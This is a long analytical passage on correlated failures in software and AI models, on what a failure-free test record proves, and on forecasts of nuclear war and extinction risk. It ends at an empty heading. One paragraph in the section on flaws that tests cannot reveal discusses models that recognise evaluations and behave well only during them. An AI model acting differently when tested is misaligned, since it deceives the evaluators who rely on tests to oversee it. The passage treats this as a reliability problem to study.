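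Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The main shared mistake was again geometric, with many agents drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs in different languages where both programs had at least one failure, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

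Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so voting removed the isolated faults and left the shared one.

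### Shared errors between language models

Companies that ask several AI models the same question also face the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models were more correlated, so replacing weak checkers with strong ones may reduce errors by less than their individual scores suggest.

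In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did poorly partly because the models shared errors and partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. A majority of 15 independent models, each with 75% accuracy, would be right about 98% of the time.

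Two models may frequently choose the same wrong answer without being especially alike, because that answer may mislead every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair with a baseline that includes how often all the other models' wrong answers match on the same question. This comparison helps in choosing a pair of checkers. But errors shared by every model are just as dangerous to someone relying on the vote as errors specific to a pair, so the baseline rate of agreement is also part of the risk.

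The same pattern appears in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) collected predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters would. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.3. However, the 0.77 correlation may overstate how similarly the models reason. If all three give an event a well-justified 10% chance and it happens, they have the same large error even though none of them reasoned badly.

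### What voting among samples assumes

Instead of consulting different models, a developer can ask one model the same question several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a model for one move at a time, and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, the vote is right with probability

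1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)

With a 0.1% error rate at every move, voting with k = 3 raises the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake from practically zero to 99.9%.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every move. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer at one of the million moves. That barely changes the average, but the vote at that move is right only 23% of the time, so the chance of solving the puzzle drops to about 23%, and more votes would lower it further.

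Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recur on the same positions by running a model twice on 10,000 random positions. No position produced an error both times, which rules out a large overlap but not a small one. At an error rate of about 0.1%, each run contains around ten errors, and even with a correlation of 0.05 between the runs, the most likely number of double errors is zero. The full puzzle was a stronger test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. There were many more such moves when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed some of the excess. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without an error.

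### Common cause and contagion

Failures can be correlated because they have a common cause, such as a shared flaw, or because one failure makes others more likely, which is called contagion. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of contagion within single answers, where a model that became confused could over-analyse the problem and grow more confused.

A shared flaw and contagion can produce opposite results for the 1,000 copies. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of breaking down, and any breakdown spreads to all the others. As with the shared flaw, either every copy fails or none does, but the chance that none fails is 0.004% instead of 99%. This is because a first failure is as likely as it is with independent copies, and contagion then spreads it to the rest.

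The difference depends on what the 1% measures. In the contagion example, it is the risk to a copy running alone, and the risk to a copy in the company's network is almost 100%. If the 1% is instead the risk to a copy in the network, a copy running alone must have a risk of only about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that none fails is 99% again. A failure rate from isolated tests can therefore be far too low for connected systems.

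Contagion and shared flaws also need different remedies. Isolating the copies stops contagion but has no effect on a flaw they all carry. Using several designs limits the damage from a flaw in one of them, though a failure could still spread between designs.

Records of past failures may not show whether each outcome changes the later risk or the risk is fixed but unknown. For example, an urn starts with one red ball and 99 white balls. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it along with another of the same colour. A red ball counts as a failure. Every failure makes the next one more likely, and every success makes it less likely. The chance of no failure in n steps is 99/(99 + n), which is exactly the survival curve for a fixed hidden hazard drawn from Beta(1, 99). Every possible sequence of successes and failures has the same probability under both models, so no amount of passive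 observation can distinguish them.

An experiment can show whether failures raise later risk or the hazard is fixed but hidden. Adding a red ball by hand raises the urn's risk at the next step from 1% to about 2%, while staging a failure in a system with a fixed hazard leaves its risk unchanged. Sinha and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by planting errors, and a fixed hidden hazard can't explain why the planted errors made later ones more likely.

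## What a record without failures proves

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of carrying a latent flaw that makes it fail on one job in a thousand, and it then completes 1,000 jobs without failing. A sound machine would always complete all 1,000, and a flawed one would do so about 37% of the time. The clean record is therefore fairly weak evidence of soundness, lowering the probability of the flaw from 10% to about 3.9%.

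Bayes' rule gives the general result for the two-case model, where q is the probability of the flaw and h is the hazard of a flawed system. After n clean steps,

P(flaw absent) = (1 - q) / ((1 - q) + q(1 - h)^n)

The denominator is the total probability of a clean record, with or without the flaw. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, because each clean step multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 - h. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, so going from 10% to 0.1% means reducing the odds 111-fold. For small h, that takes about 4.7/h clean steps.

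| Hazard if flawed (h) | Clean steps needed to cut the probability of a flaw from 10% to 0.1% | Probability of a flaw after 1,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | practically zero |
| 1% | 469 | 0.0005% |
| 0.1% | about 4,700 | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | about 47,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in a million | about 4.7 million | 9.99% |

A record without failures quickly rules out flaws that cause frequent failures, but it is weak evidence against flaws that rarely cause them. This matters less for short-term use, because a flaw that 1,000 steps can't rule out may also be unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw with a failure probability h of one in a million per step, the risk from that flaw after 1,000 clean steps is about 0.01% over the next 1,000 steps and almost 10% over the next ten million.

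Someone who is certain that the hazard is 1% at every step learns nothing about it from survival. Most people would start to doubt the 1% after 1,000 clean steps, but a model with a known constant rate doesn't allow the rate to be revised. If the rate is unknown and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chance of surviving m more steps after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of surviving a given number of further steps rises as the record grows, but the chance of doubling a long record is only slightly better than half.

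Classical statistics avoids prior probabilities by asking how often an unsafe system would pass the test. Slides by Strigini (2021) cite a RAND calculation for self-driving cars. To establish with 95% confidence that a car kills someone at most about once per 100 million miles, a company would need 275 million test miles without a fatality, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. The 95% means that a car with a higher fatality rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing. A car that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible its safety was beforehand. A car exactly at the limit would also have a 95% chance of a fatal accident in the next 275 million miles. Strigini concludes that testing in operation can't by itself give confidence over a longer future period, so assessors need to use what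 they knew before the test.

### Systems that may be perfect

Some software engineers express that earlier knowledge as a probability that the system has no dangerous flaw at all. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) traces its version of the idea to the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim they are free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might have been able to argue that its design had no faults.

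Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect means only that it will never have a critical failure. Since nobody can be certain of this, assessors give it a probability, the immune fraction 1 - q.

A backup that may be perfect avoids much of the problem of correlated failures. Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, but a backup is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, so its perfection can't depend on which demand arrives. If the primary system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both fail on a given demand with probability at most 1 in 100,000. The true figure may be lower, since an imperfect backup may still work when the primary system fails. Littlewood and Rushby caution that this multiplication treats both numbers as known. If assessors are unsure of them, their doubts about the two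 may be correlated.

The backup is either perfect throughout or imperfect throughout, so the risk of failure can't exceed the 1% chance that it is imperfect, however many demands there are. Compounding that 1 in 100,000 over 10,000 demands would wrongly give a risk of 9.5%.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) compares two ways to be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 independent demands. Engineers can show either that it fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands or that it has a 90% chance of containing no faults. The second claim also applies to other uses with the same range of demands and required responses, while a failure rate is harder to transfer because it depends on how often each demand occurs.

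The evidence for such a claim might be a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or an organisation's record with similar products. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that this record is ambiguous, because nobody can know that the earlier products were free of faults, only that they ran for a long time without showing any. They suggest replacing the hazard of zero with a very small positive one, which adds a background risk in the sense used earlier. They also acknowledge that general evidence on how well development methods prevent faults is not widely available. The 90% figure is therefore probably the weakest part of the argument, and the long-run forecast depends on it more than on anything else.

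### The worst case after a clean record

The Bayesian calculation also requires a value for h, the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) call this testability in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. If engineers could show that any fault would cause failure on at least 1 test in 1,000, about 4,700 clean tests would be enough for the reduction in the table. Strigini and Povyakalo object that engineers usually can't demonstrate such a minimum, and they don't expect much from expert judgement either. People estimate probabilities well when they get prompt feedback, as weather forecasters and racing bookmakers do, but a software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

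Strigini and Povyakalo therefore ask which value of h gives the lowest chance of surviving m more steps after n clean ones. For a given h, that chance is S(n + m)/S(n), or

((1 - q) + q(1 - h)^(n+m)) / ((1 - q) + q(1 - h)^n)

The risk of failure after a clean record is highest at an intermediate h, where the flaw causes failures rarely enough to have gone unnoticed but often enough to cause one soon. If h is close to 1, a single clean step almost rules out the flaw, and if h is close to zero, the flaw hardly ever causes a failure. With q at 10% and n and m both 1,000, the worst value of h is about 0.072%. A flawed system then has a 49% chance of passing the first 1,000 steps and, if it passes, a 51% chance of failing during the next 1,000. Even in this worst case, a system with a clean record has a 97.4% chance of surviving the next 1,000 steps.

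No spread of possible hazards among flawed systems can give a lower figure than the single worst one. The result depends only on q and on the ratio of future steps to past ones:

| Future steps, relative to the clean record | Guaranteed survival if q = 50% | Guaranteed survival if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| As many | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 times as many | 59.6% | 92.7% |
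| 100 times as many | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 90% |

A clean record greatly strengthens the survival guarantee for a future of similar length, but adds very little for one a hundred times longer. Over an unlimited future, the guarantee falls back to 1 - q, the figure the assessor started with, because the worst flaw is then one that causes failures so rarely that the record contains almost no evidence about it.

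Assumptions that look pessimistic at first can turn out to be optimistic. Suppose an assessor assumes that a flawed system is equally likely to have any hazard between 0 and 100%, which makes its average hazard 50%. After 1,000 clean steps, this assessor puts the risk over the next 1,000 at about 0.006%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case. Under this assumption, most possible flaws are so severe that the first few clean steps rule them out.

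Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessors who can justify a few probabilities but not a whole distribution. It works as follows:

1. The assessor chooses a model of failure, such as a fixed unknown hazard with independent steps.
2. The assessor states only the probabilities that the evidence supports. These might be 90% that the hazard is zero, 9% that it is above zero but at most 1 in 1,000, and 1% that it is higher.
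3. The assessor considers every distribution of the hazard that agrees with those statements, and updates each one on the record with Bayes' rule.
4. The lowest survival probability among the results is the one that the assessor reports.

Salako and Muhammad worked out what the worst of the infinitely many possible distributions looks like. It puts all the probability of each range on a single hazard. After a record without failures, one hazard is the most dangerous, and the probability of each range sits as close to that hazard as the range allows.

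Assuming less about the hazard in advance requires much more testing. In one comparison, an assessor who treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 90.2% confident that the next 500 will also be free of failures. A second assessor uses only the total probability that this distribution gives to each of three ranges: up to 1 in 1,000,000, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The second assessor needs 49,322 demands without a failure for the same confidence, almost eleven times as many.

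In the same 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad extended the future period without limit. The guaranteed confidence after a clean record then shrinks to the smallest probability of fault-freeness consistent with the assessor's statements and the record. With the 90%, 9% and 1% above, 10,000 clean steps raise this probability from 90% to 90.9%, and no further testing can raise it noticeably. The record practically rules out the 1%, because a hazard above 1 in 1,000 would very probably have caused a failure. It can't rule out the 9%, because the assessor never said how far above zero those hazards are.

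If the record contains even one failure, the system isn't perfect, and the guaranteed confidence in failure-free operation over an unlimited future is zero. Over a fixed future period, how much one failure lowers the guarantee depends on what else the assessor can justify. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, as successes accumulate, the guarantee approaches 100% if there has never been a failure, but only 90.5% if there has been one. With weaker initial statements, the limit after one failure is 0.0045%. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this sensitivity as realistic. When a product with a reputation for near-perfection fails because of its design, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the old argument for its safety no longer applies.

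### Extending use in stages

A record without failures supports a forecast about as long as the record, so a developer can start with a short period of use and extend it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think aircraft certification already works this way. An aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests add almost nothing to a lifetime forecast, but they can support a forecast for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure can then support a forecast for the next six, with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues regard this as the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries like this one, but the paper only proposes studies to test it, including asking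 certifiers whether they find it plausible.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the approach to self-driving cars. The developer limits early operation to keep the risk acceptable and expands it as evidence of safe driving builds up.

Multiplying the guarantees for successive stages gives too low a figure for surviving them all. Suppose q is 10% and each stage is as long as the whole record before it. The guarantee for each stage is 97.4%, and multiplying ten of these gives 77%, but the guarantee for the entire future never drops below 90%. The product is too low because the worst case for each stage assumes a different flaw, with a hazard of 0.072% after 1,000 clean steps, half that after 2,000, and so on, and a single system can't have all these hazards at once.

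The first stage starts with little or no record, so any estimate of its safety depends almost entirely on the prior probability. Passengers and bystanders in that stage bear the risk that the record is meant to rule out for everyone who comes later.

### Tests that may be correlated

These guarantees assume that the steps are independent once the hazard is fixed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if an assessor doubts this. Their model has two unknowns, the average probability x that the system fails on a demand and the probability λ that, after a failure, it fails again on the next demand. The tests are independent if λ equals x, while failures and successes both cluster if λ is larger.

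In the extreme case where λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 - x however long the record is. A system that fails on 10% of demands on average has a 90% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

Salako and Zhao imagined three assessors with different prior beliefs about x, each with a 5% suspicion of positive correlation. Each assessor wanted to know whether x was at most 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao take this target from Sizewell B, where they say it applied to the hard-wired system. (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give the same figure for the software system, but Littlewood and Rushby give 1 in 1,000 for that system.) As tests without failures accumulated, each assessor's guaranteed confidence that x met the target rose, peaked and then fell toward zero.

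A very long clean record can lower confidence in a system's reliability, because independent failures would make such a record very unlikely. If the system fails independently on 1 demand in 100,000, its chance of passing ten million tests is about 4 in 10^44. A much worse system could easily pass them all if every test repeated the first result. Once the record is long enough, correlation becomes the better explanation, even if it seemed unlikely at first. For example, the tests might all be easy, or the checking procedure might be missing failures.

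The possibility of perfection prevents this collapse by providing another explanation for a long clean record. In a second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, take the example of a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure contains no faults. As clean tests accumulate, guaranteed confidence that x is below a limit b rises toward

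0.7 / (0.7 + (1 - b)φ)

where φ is the prior probability that the tests are positively correlated. With b at 1 in 10,000, the ceiling is about 98.6% if φ is 1% and 93.3% if φ is 5%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it, because a perfect system and a fully correlated one both keep passing. The assessor needs some other evidence to tell them apart.

A few failures can leave an assessor more confident than none would. If every test repeated the first result, a success could never follow a failure, so seeing that sequence proves that the tests are not perfectly correlated. A long run of successes after that is stronger evidence of reliability. This applies to systems that nobody expects to be perfect, such as self-driving cars. For the reactor system, a failure would rule out perfection, which is the best explanation of its clean record.

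The collapse concerns the average failure rate x, and survival can behave differently. If λ is 1 and real use continues the test sequence, a system that passes its first test never fails. The danger comes from anything that makes test results a poor guide to real use, such as harder demands or failures that the testers missed. Salako and Zhao suggest investigating whether the probability of future failure-free operation is less sensitive to these doubts than the failure rate.

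### Flaws that tests cannot reveal

Let g be the probability that a flawed system visibly fails at a step of the test, and keep h for the probability that it fails at a step of real use. The test record only provides information about g. After n clean tests,

P(flaw present) = q(1 - g)^n / ((1 - q) + q(1 - g)^n)

If g is zero, this equals q for every n, so even a million clean tests don't change the assessor's estimate. There are at least three ways for g to be zero while h is large.

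A flaw can lie dormant until something triggers it. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it crash on a certain date. Before that date, a faulty program works as well as a sound one, so after 10,000 clean runs the probability of the fault is still 10%, and so is the risk of a crash on the date. An assessor who wrongly assumed that any fault would cause failure on 1 run in 1,000 would put the probability of a fault at about 0.0005%, some 20,000 times too low. Triggers that come up occasionally during testing are less of a problem. If 1 run in 100 includes the trigger, a fault is one hundredth as likely to cause failure on a given run as it would be if every run included it, and the assessor needs about 100 times as many runs to reach the same confidence.

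Test conditions may also differ from conditions in use. A self-driving car that can't recognise a pedestrian in snow can pass any number of tests in dry weather. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of how far clean runs in one setting can support confidence in another. It combines 200 clean runs in the new setting with a varying number from the old one, and links the two settings with a 90% confidence figure, which reflects that adverse scenarios are rarer in the new setting. Raising the number of old runs from zero to 1,000 lifts guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The prior assumptions, including the assumed link between the settings, set that ceiling, so further runs in the old setting can't raise it.

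Even under the right conditions, testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a car's driving software. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. They also find that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. If testers notice only half of the failures, g is half as large and a clean record needs to be about twice as long.

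The third possibility is a system that recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Researchers have found that current language models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and the written reasoning of some models includes remarks that a task looks like a test. Recognising a test doesn't imply behaving better in it, but if a flawed model always recognises tests and never misbehaves in them, g is zero. If it recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of the rest, g is 0.01%. Cutting the probability of the flaw from 10% to 0.1% then takes about 47,000 clean tests, instead of the 469 needed if the model recognised none.

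Conservative Bayesian inference still has this problem if the assessor's model treats tests and use as the same. With q at 10%, the table above gives a guaranteed survival probability of 97.4% over a future as long as the clean record. If the flaw can't cause a failure in tests but causes one soon after release, the true probability is about 90%. The 90% guarantee for an unlimited future still holds because it doesn't depend on the record.

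An assessor may be unsure whether the tests could reveal a flaw. Suppose the probability of a flaw, q, is 10%, and one flaw in five would be invisible in testing. A long clean record rules out the visible ones, which lowers the probability of a flaw to 2.2%. The probability that there is no flaw therefore can't rise above 97.8%, a ceiling of the same kind as in the reactor example.

Developers can estimate g by planting a known flaw in some copies of the system, mixing them with ordinary copies, and running the usual tests on all of them. If the tests catch most of the flawed copies, a clean record is good evidence against flaws of that type. If all the flawed copies pass, a clean record is weak evidence, however long it is. The result applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones, and a flaw that arises by accident or conceals itself may be harder to detect than a planted one.

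## Estimates of how long humanity survives

Nobody can run experiments on copies of human civilisation to see what makes it fail. The only evidence is our own history, which for most modern dangers covers less than a century. Forecasts for the next hundred or ten thousand years therefore depend heavily on how the forecaster extends a short-term estimate.

### A century without nuclear war

Experts have put the chance of nuclear war in the next year at around 1%. Compounding that over a century gives a 63% chance of war. One critic objects that this method treats a forecaster's opinion like the known bias of a coin, so even 50 years of peace would not lower the estimate.

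The critic compared two models that both start with a 5% annual risk of war, set deliberately high to make the gap between them easy to see. With a fixed risk that is independent from year to year, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6%. If the annual risk is constant but unknown, and the model updates its estimate after each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 24% in the fixed-risk model and 43% in the updating model.

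A Beta(1, 19) distribution for the annual rate, which has a mean of 5%, gives a 16% chance of a peaceful century, almost the same as the critic's learning model. After 40 years without war, the estimated annual risk falls to 1.7%.

A rough calculation from the historical record also comes close to the critic's realistic figures. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and the 77 years since have passed without a nuclear war. If every annual probability of war was equally likely beforehand, the risk for the next year is about 1.3%. The chance of war within a century is then 72% if that annual risk stays constant, or 56% if the estimate is lowered after each year without war.

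The learning model assumes that the years are exchangeable, so it cannot account for a new arms race or a treaty. Its author accepts that it is unsuitable over long periods, because the underlying risk changes. As a rough guide, the author advises distrusting simple compounding when the forecast covers at least as many years as the data. When the data cover far more years than the forecast, there is little left to learn about the rate, and simple compounding works well.

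The annual risk implied by a long-term forecast also depends on the model. A 50% chance of war within a century means 0.69% a year if the annual risk is fixed. A Beta(1, 100) distribution for the annual risk also gives a 50% chance over the century, but the risk in the first year is 0.99%.

### Average hazard and average lifetime

The same problem arises for extinction as for nuclear war, and it becomes much worse over longer periods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity faces an extinction risk of 1% a year, and a 10% chance that the risk is only one in a million a year. At a constant annual risk p, the average survival time is 1/p years, so humanity would last 100 years on average in the first case and a million in the second. The expected survival time is therefore about 100,000 years, almost all of which comes from the 10% chance of the lower risk. Calculating it from the average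 risk of 0.9% a year would wrongly give 111 years.

| Years | Survival, hazard unknown | Survival, hazard of 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 9.9% | about 5 in 10^40 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7% | practically zero |

The two forecasts are nearly the same for the first century but differ widely after 1,000 years, because if humanity has survived that long, it is almost certainly in the safe case.

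The expected lifetime can mislead too. In this example it is 100,000 years, but there is a 50% chance of extinction within 81 years. If the low risk were one in a billion, the expected lifetime would rise to 100 million years, while the chance of surviving the first thousand years would hardly change. The expected lifetime is not much use alone when it depends so heavily on the guess about the safest case.

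*Extinction risk and longtermism* finds the same problem in a figure from climate economics. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The paper considers the first figure plausible and the second much too low. Using a constant rate would make sense for someone certain of it, but even a 10% chance that the true rate is one in a million a year raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years to 9.9%.

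### Weitzman and the lowest discount rate

Economists have faced this problem with interest rates. They discount future money at some rate r, so a dollar in t years is worth exp(-rt) dollars today. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered what to do when nobody knows the right rate for the distant future.

His answer follows from averaging the present values instead of the rates. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. A million dollars in 100 years is then worth about $368,000 or $900 today, an average of roughly $184,000. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only $18,000. The single rate that produces the correct average is 1.7% over 100 years and 1.07% over 1,000. It falls toward 1% over longer periods because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing to the average.

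This is the calculation for an unknown hazard, with r in place of p. The connection is closest if society discounts the future only because it may not survive to see it. The discount factor for a given year is then the probability of surviving until that year. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord proposes discounting only for this reason in his book *The Precipice*, and adds that the catastrophe rate must vary over time.

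The effect requires the rate to persist. If a new rate were drawn independently each year, there would be no such effect, as with hazards. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) shows the effect for uncertain rates that are highly correlated over time, and measures its size using two centuries of American interest rates. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues report in *Declining Discount Rates* (2014) that Britain and France have adopted the idea and use discount rates that decline with time.

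### Thorstad's argument about high risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who consider this risk high often conclude that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that high risk tends to weaken that conclusion.

He starts from a model by Ord and Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

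v(1 - r) + v(1 - r)² + ... = v(1 - r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone reduces this century's risk r by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 - r)/r for the rest, a total of v/r. The reduction is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is a tenth as long on average. A cut of one percentage point, by contrast, is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

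If later centuries grow in value, high risk reduces the value of safety measures even more. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of its number, and let v be the value of this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk per century is 20%, and 49,950v if it is 0.2%. Lasting safety measures don't add much value at high risk either. At 20%, even a 90% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only 45v in the model without growth.

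What could make the reduction very valuable is a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
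| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The large values require both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. (His text attaches the 160v to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16v there.)

### Risks conditional on survival

Critics of the constant-risk model point out that the risk in the 80th century is conditional on surviving the first 79. If the risk is 10% per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 4,100. A civilisation that survives that long probably faced a risk below 10% per century. One critic compares it to a sports team that is expected to win 30% of its games and wins more than half. It is more likely that the forecast was too low than that the team kept getting lucky.

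Even a small initial doubt about the 10% estimate can greatly lower the forecast risk as humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to the risk being 0.1% per century and a 99% probability to its being 10%. If humanity survives to the start of the 80th century, the probability of the lower risk rises to 97%, and the forecast risk for the century falls from 9.9% to about 0.35%. The constant-risk model can't make this revision because it gives the safer case zero probability, which is a strong assumption.

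Thorstad replied that a constant rate can serve as a rough average if risk doesn't vary much between centuries, and that anyone who assumes a declining hazard needs to give a reason for it. On the usual account, technology drives existential risk and is advancing quickly, so risk might well rise. He also objected that assigning a probability to a model is not an argument for it.

His demand for a reason is fair if the claim is that the world will become safer. But the forecast hazard can fall even if the world does not become safer, just as it fell for the fleet of machines that never improved. It falls only if the forecast starts with some probability that the world is low-risk, and that probability also has to be justified. Humanity's long history is weak evidence for a low-risk world, because the technologies that worry people now did not exist for most of it.

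Selection raises the expected length of the future more than it raises the value of reducing risk. Suppose humanity is equally likely to face a permanent risk of 40% or 0.01% per century. The average risk this century is then 20%, and the future is worth about 5,000v on average. The formula fv gives a value of 0.1v for cutting this century's risk by a tenth in both cases, so the cut is worth 0.1v overall. Multiplying the average cut, two percentage points, by the average value of the future gives 100v, which is a thousand times too high because the high risk and the long future belong to different cases. If the risk is 40%, the future is short even after the cut, and if it is 0.01%, there is hardly any risk to remove.

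Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds under uncertainty about a constant risk. It is much more sensitive to the possibility that today's danger is real but temporary. A 1% chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% adds 1.6v, sixteen times the value in the constant-risk model. He accepted that a small probability of this kind can matter a great deal, but replied that it still reduces the estimate, that other doubts reduce it further, and that a risk that falls may rise again.

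### Reasons to expect a safer future

The paper examines three reasons to expect a sharp fall in risk. Humanity might grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how that would lower risk a thousandfold. Humanity might also settle other planets, which would protect it from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and total risk at 1 in 6, so removing natural risk would barely change the total. Engineered diseases and hostile AI systems might spread to the other planets.

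The third reason is that richer societies may spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument, but objects that an early model of it by Aschenbrenner treats consumption rather than technology as the source of risk. He also doubts that countries would spend enough on a benefit they share with the whole world.

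Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the first objection with a model in which new technology directly raises the hazard and society can lower it by giving up some consumption. As in the earlier sections, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the total hazard over all time is finite. That depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and the total is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total finite, so catastrophe is certain.

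They simulate a case with γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and the chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever is about 65%. If the hazard stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be zero. The model offers a mechanism for the falling hazard, but the simulation assumes that society always makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety. They cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal, so the 65% is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

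### State risks and transition risks

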